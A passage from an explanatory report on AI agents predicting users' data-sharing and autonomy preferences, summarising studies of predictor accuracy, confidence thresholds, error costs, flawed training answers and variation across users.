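If an agent could predict each user's answers, the choice between defaults and settings would matter less. Wu and colleagues built such a predictor from the survey answers of 181 people. It combines a language model, which reads a person's earlier decisions, with a method that finds other people who made similar choices. Its overall accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 69.3% for always guessing "share".

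In 100 typical decisions, the predictor would refuse about ten requests that the user would have allowed, and share about five pieces of information that the user wanted to keep private. The sharing mistakes are more serious because the information can't be made private again, while an unnecessary refusal can be fixed with a question.

The predictor can avoid many mistakes by deciding only when it is confident. When it did this, it was right 94.4% of the time but decided only 25.9% of cases. Out of 100 requests, it would decide about 26, get one or two of those wrong, and leave 74 to the user, so it saves far fewer prompts than auto mode does. The predictor learned only from "always share" and "never share" answers, so these figures exclude cases where people wanted the agent to ask again.

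People's answers also aren't always good training data. When participants mistakenly thought a tool needed a piece of information, they shared it 78% of the time. A predictor trained on such answers would repeat the error without asking. Clicks on "allow" made from habit or fatigue would also skew its predictions. Yan's suggestion avoids part of this problem. After Nadia has approved several messages to the same supplier, the agent could propose a rule for that supplier alone, which she would have to confirm.

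Agents without a purpose-built predictor do worse at guessing how much freedom a user wants. Oh and colleagues tested nine language models on simulated users who preferred the agent to prepare work, suggest it or carry it out, depending on the task. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference 52.4% of the time. Another model did the work better when it reasoned for longer, but it didn't get better at matching these preferences.

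Prediction also works much better for some people than for others. The predictor by Wu and colleagues was right 97.6% of the time on average for the fifth of users it handled best, and 69.7% for the fifth it handled worst. Users who were easier to predict tended to make similar decisions in every area and had given the predictor more past decisions to learn from. One of the hardest users to predict was generally willing to share information about travel, fitness and smart-home devices but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social life. The predictor was right about this person only 49% of the time, although a few written rules could have described these preferences quite well.
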